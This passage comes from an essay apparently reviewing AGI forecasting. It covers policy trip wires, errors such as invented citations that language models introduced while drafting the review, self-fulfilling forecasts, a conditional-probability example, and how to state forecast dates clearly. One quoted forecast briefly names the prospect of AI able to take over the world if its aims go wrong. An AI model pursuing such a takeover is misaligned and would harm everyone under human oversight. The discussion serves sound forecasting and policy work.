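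They advise against "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, but none changed policy dramatically on its own. Thresholds are also hard to define in advance, and when AI reaches one, experts argue about what it means.

Their own examples have this problem. By autumn 2026, one report put AI's time horizon at about a working week, only one doubling short of two weeks. Whether that is close to completing projects of several weeks depends on the success rate required and on whether a self-contained test counts as a project, and the example specifies neither. Without a prior commitment, officials can explain away each threshold as AI passes it. A government could therefore commit to a review without committing to a particular response. For example, it could name the measurement, the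 body that will report it and the number of days within which ministers must meet.

Even a prompt review may come too late. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if AGI arrives in the late 2020s, governments may have to make their most important decisions before the evidence is available.

Language models wrote most of the review's text. The researchers gave outlines and direction to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5, then checked and revised the drafts. They found invented papers, misattributed quotations and overstated claims, and each co-author went through every reference at the end.

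That process was good at catching false citations but less good at catching outdated or misread ones. The published text still repeats Armstrong and Sotala's withdrawn comparison of experts and non-experts, and wrongly describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment. People make such mistakes too, and it is unclear whether people or the models introduced these. The review also advises that forecasters should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, but its method used models built by some of those organisations.

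### Dates that depend on choices

Unlike a forecast of a volcanic eruption, a forecast of AGI can affect when the event happens. An early date attracts money and researchers, which may speed up development. It may also lead governments to regulate, which may slow development down. A late date can discourage investment or make people complacent.

Sarma and colleagues compare this to Moore's Law, which began as an observation about how fast computer chips were improving. The American semiconductor industry then built its plans around it. Gordon Moore said it became "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up with the trend. Engineers still had to make the improvements happen, so a popular forecast can't produce AGI if the necessary ideas are missing.

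Forecasters can deal with this by stating what they assume people will do. The AI Futures Project conditions its dates on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. That condition can fail in practice, since laboratories paused some of their training in 2026. A reader who wants an overall probability has to allow for both possibilities:

P(AGI by t) = P(full speed) × P(AGI by t, given full speed) + P(slowdown) × P(AGI by t, given slowdown).

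Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 if developers work at full speed and a 10% chance if they slow down substantially. If the chance of such a slowdown is 30%, the overall probability is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%. Quoting the 50% without its condition would overstate the overall probability by 12 percentage points.

The separate figures are also more useful to a government than the 38%, because they show how much difference a slowdown would make. Sarma and colleagues think one reason officials have made little use of forecasts is that a single probability doesn't show what their decisions would change.

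One reader of Ord's essay argued that people worried about early AGI should put more effort into delaying it and less into preparing for it. If they succeed in delaying it, forecasts of an early date will look wrong, and critics may say the danger was never real. A forecaster can guard against this only by publishing beforehand that the forecast assumes no successful effort to delay AGI.

### Saying a date so that people hear the range

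Ord thinks most people take a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened, though academics may hope they will take it as a median. A forecaster whose median is 2038 sees a 50% chance that the year will pass without the event, but a listener who has heard only "2038" will then say the forecast failed.

Readers of Ord's essay argued about the title of *AI 2027*. One thought a later year would have kept the scenario relevant for longer and spared its authors from ridicule after 2027. Another replied that people need to hear about a serious danger that might come soon, even if it probably won't. Both have a point, and since a title can't state a probability, a forecaster can give it in the first sentence of the text.

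The same reader asked how to answer friends who have no interest in statistics. Ord suggested telling them that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. This is easy to follow and gives two dates instead of one, but "can't rule out" could mean 2% or 40%. "Perhaps a one in five chance" is about as short and much clearer, if that is what the speaker believes.

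A fuller statement gives an early, a middle and a late date, and names the event. Ord's forecast could be put like this:

> As of March 2026, there is a 10% chance that by 2029 AI will be able to take over the world if its aims go wrong, and will be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. There is a 50% chance of this by 2038. There is a 10% chance that it will take more than a hundred years or never happen.

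A forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown should also include that assumption. The date at the start matters because forecasts keep circulating after forecasters change their minds, as Kokotajlo did between March and November 2026.

When the audience faces a particular decision, the forecaster can leave out the median. A minister considering a five-year programme mainly needs to know the chance that it will finish too late. On Ord's figures, that chance is about one in five.
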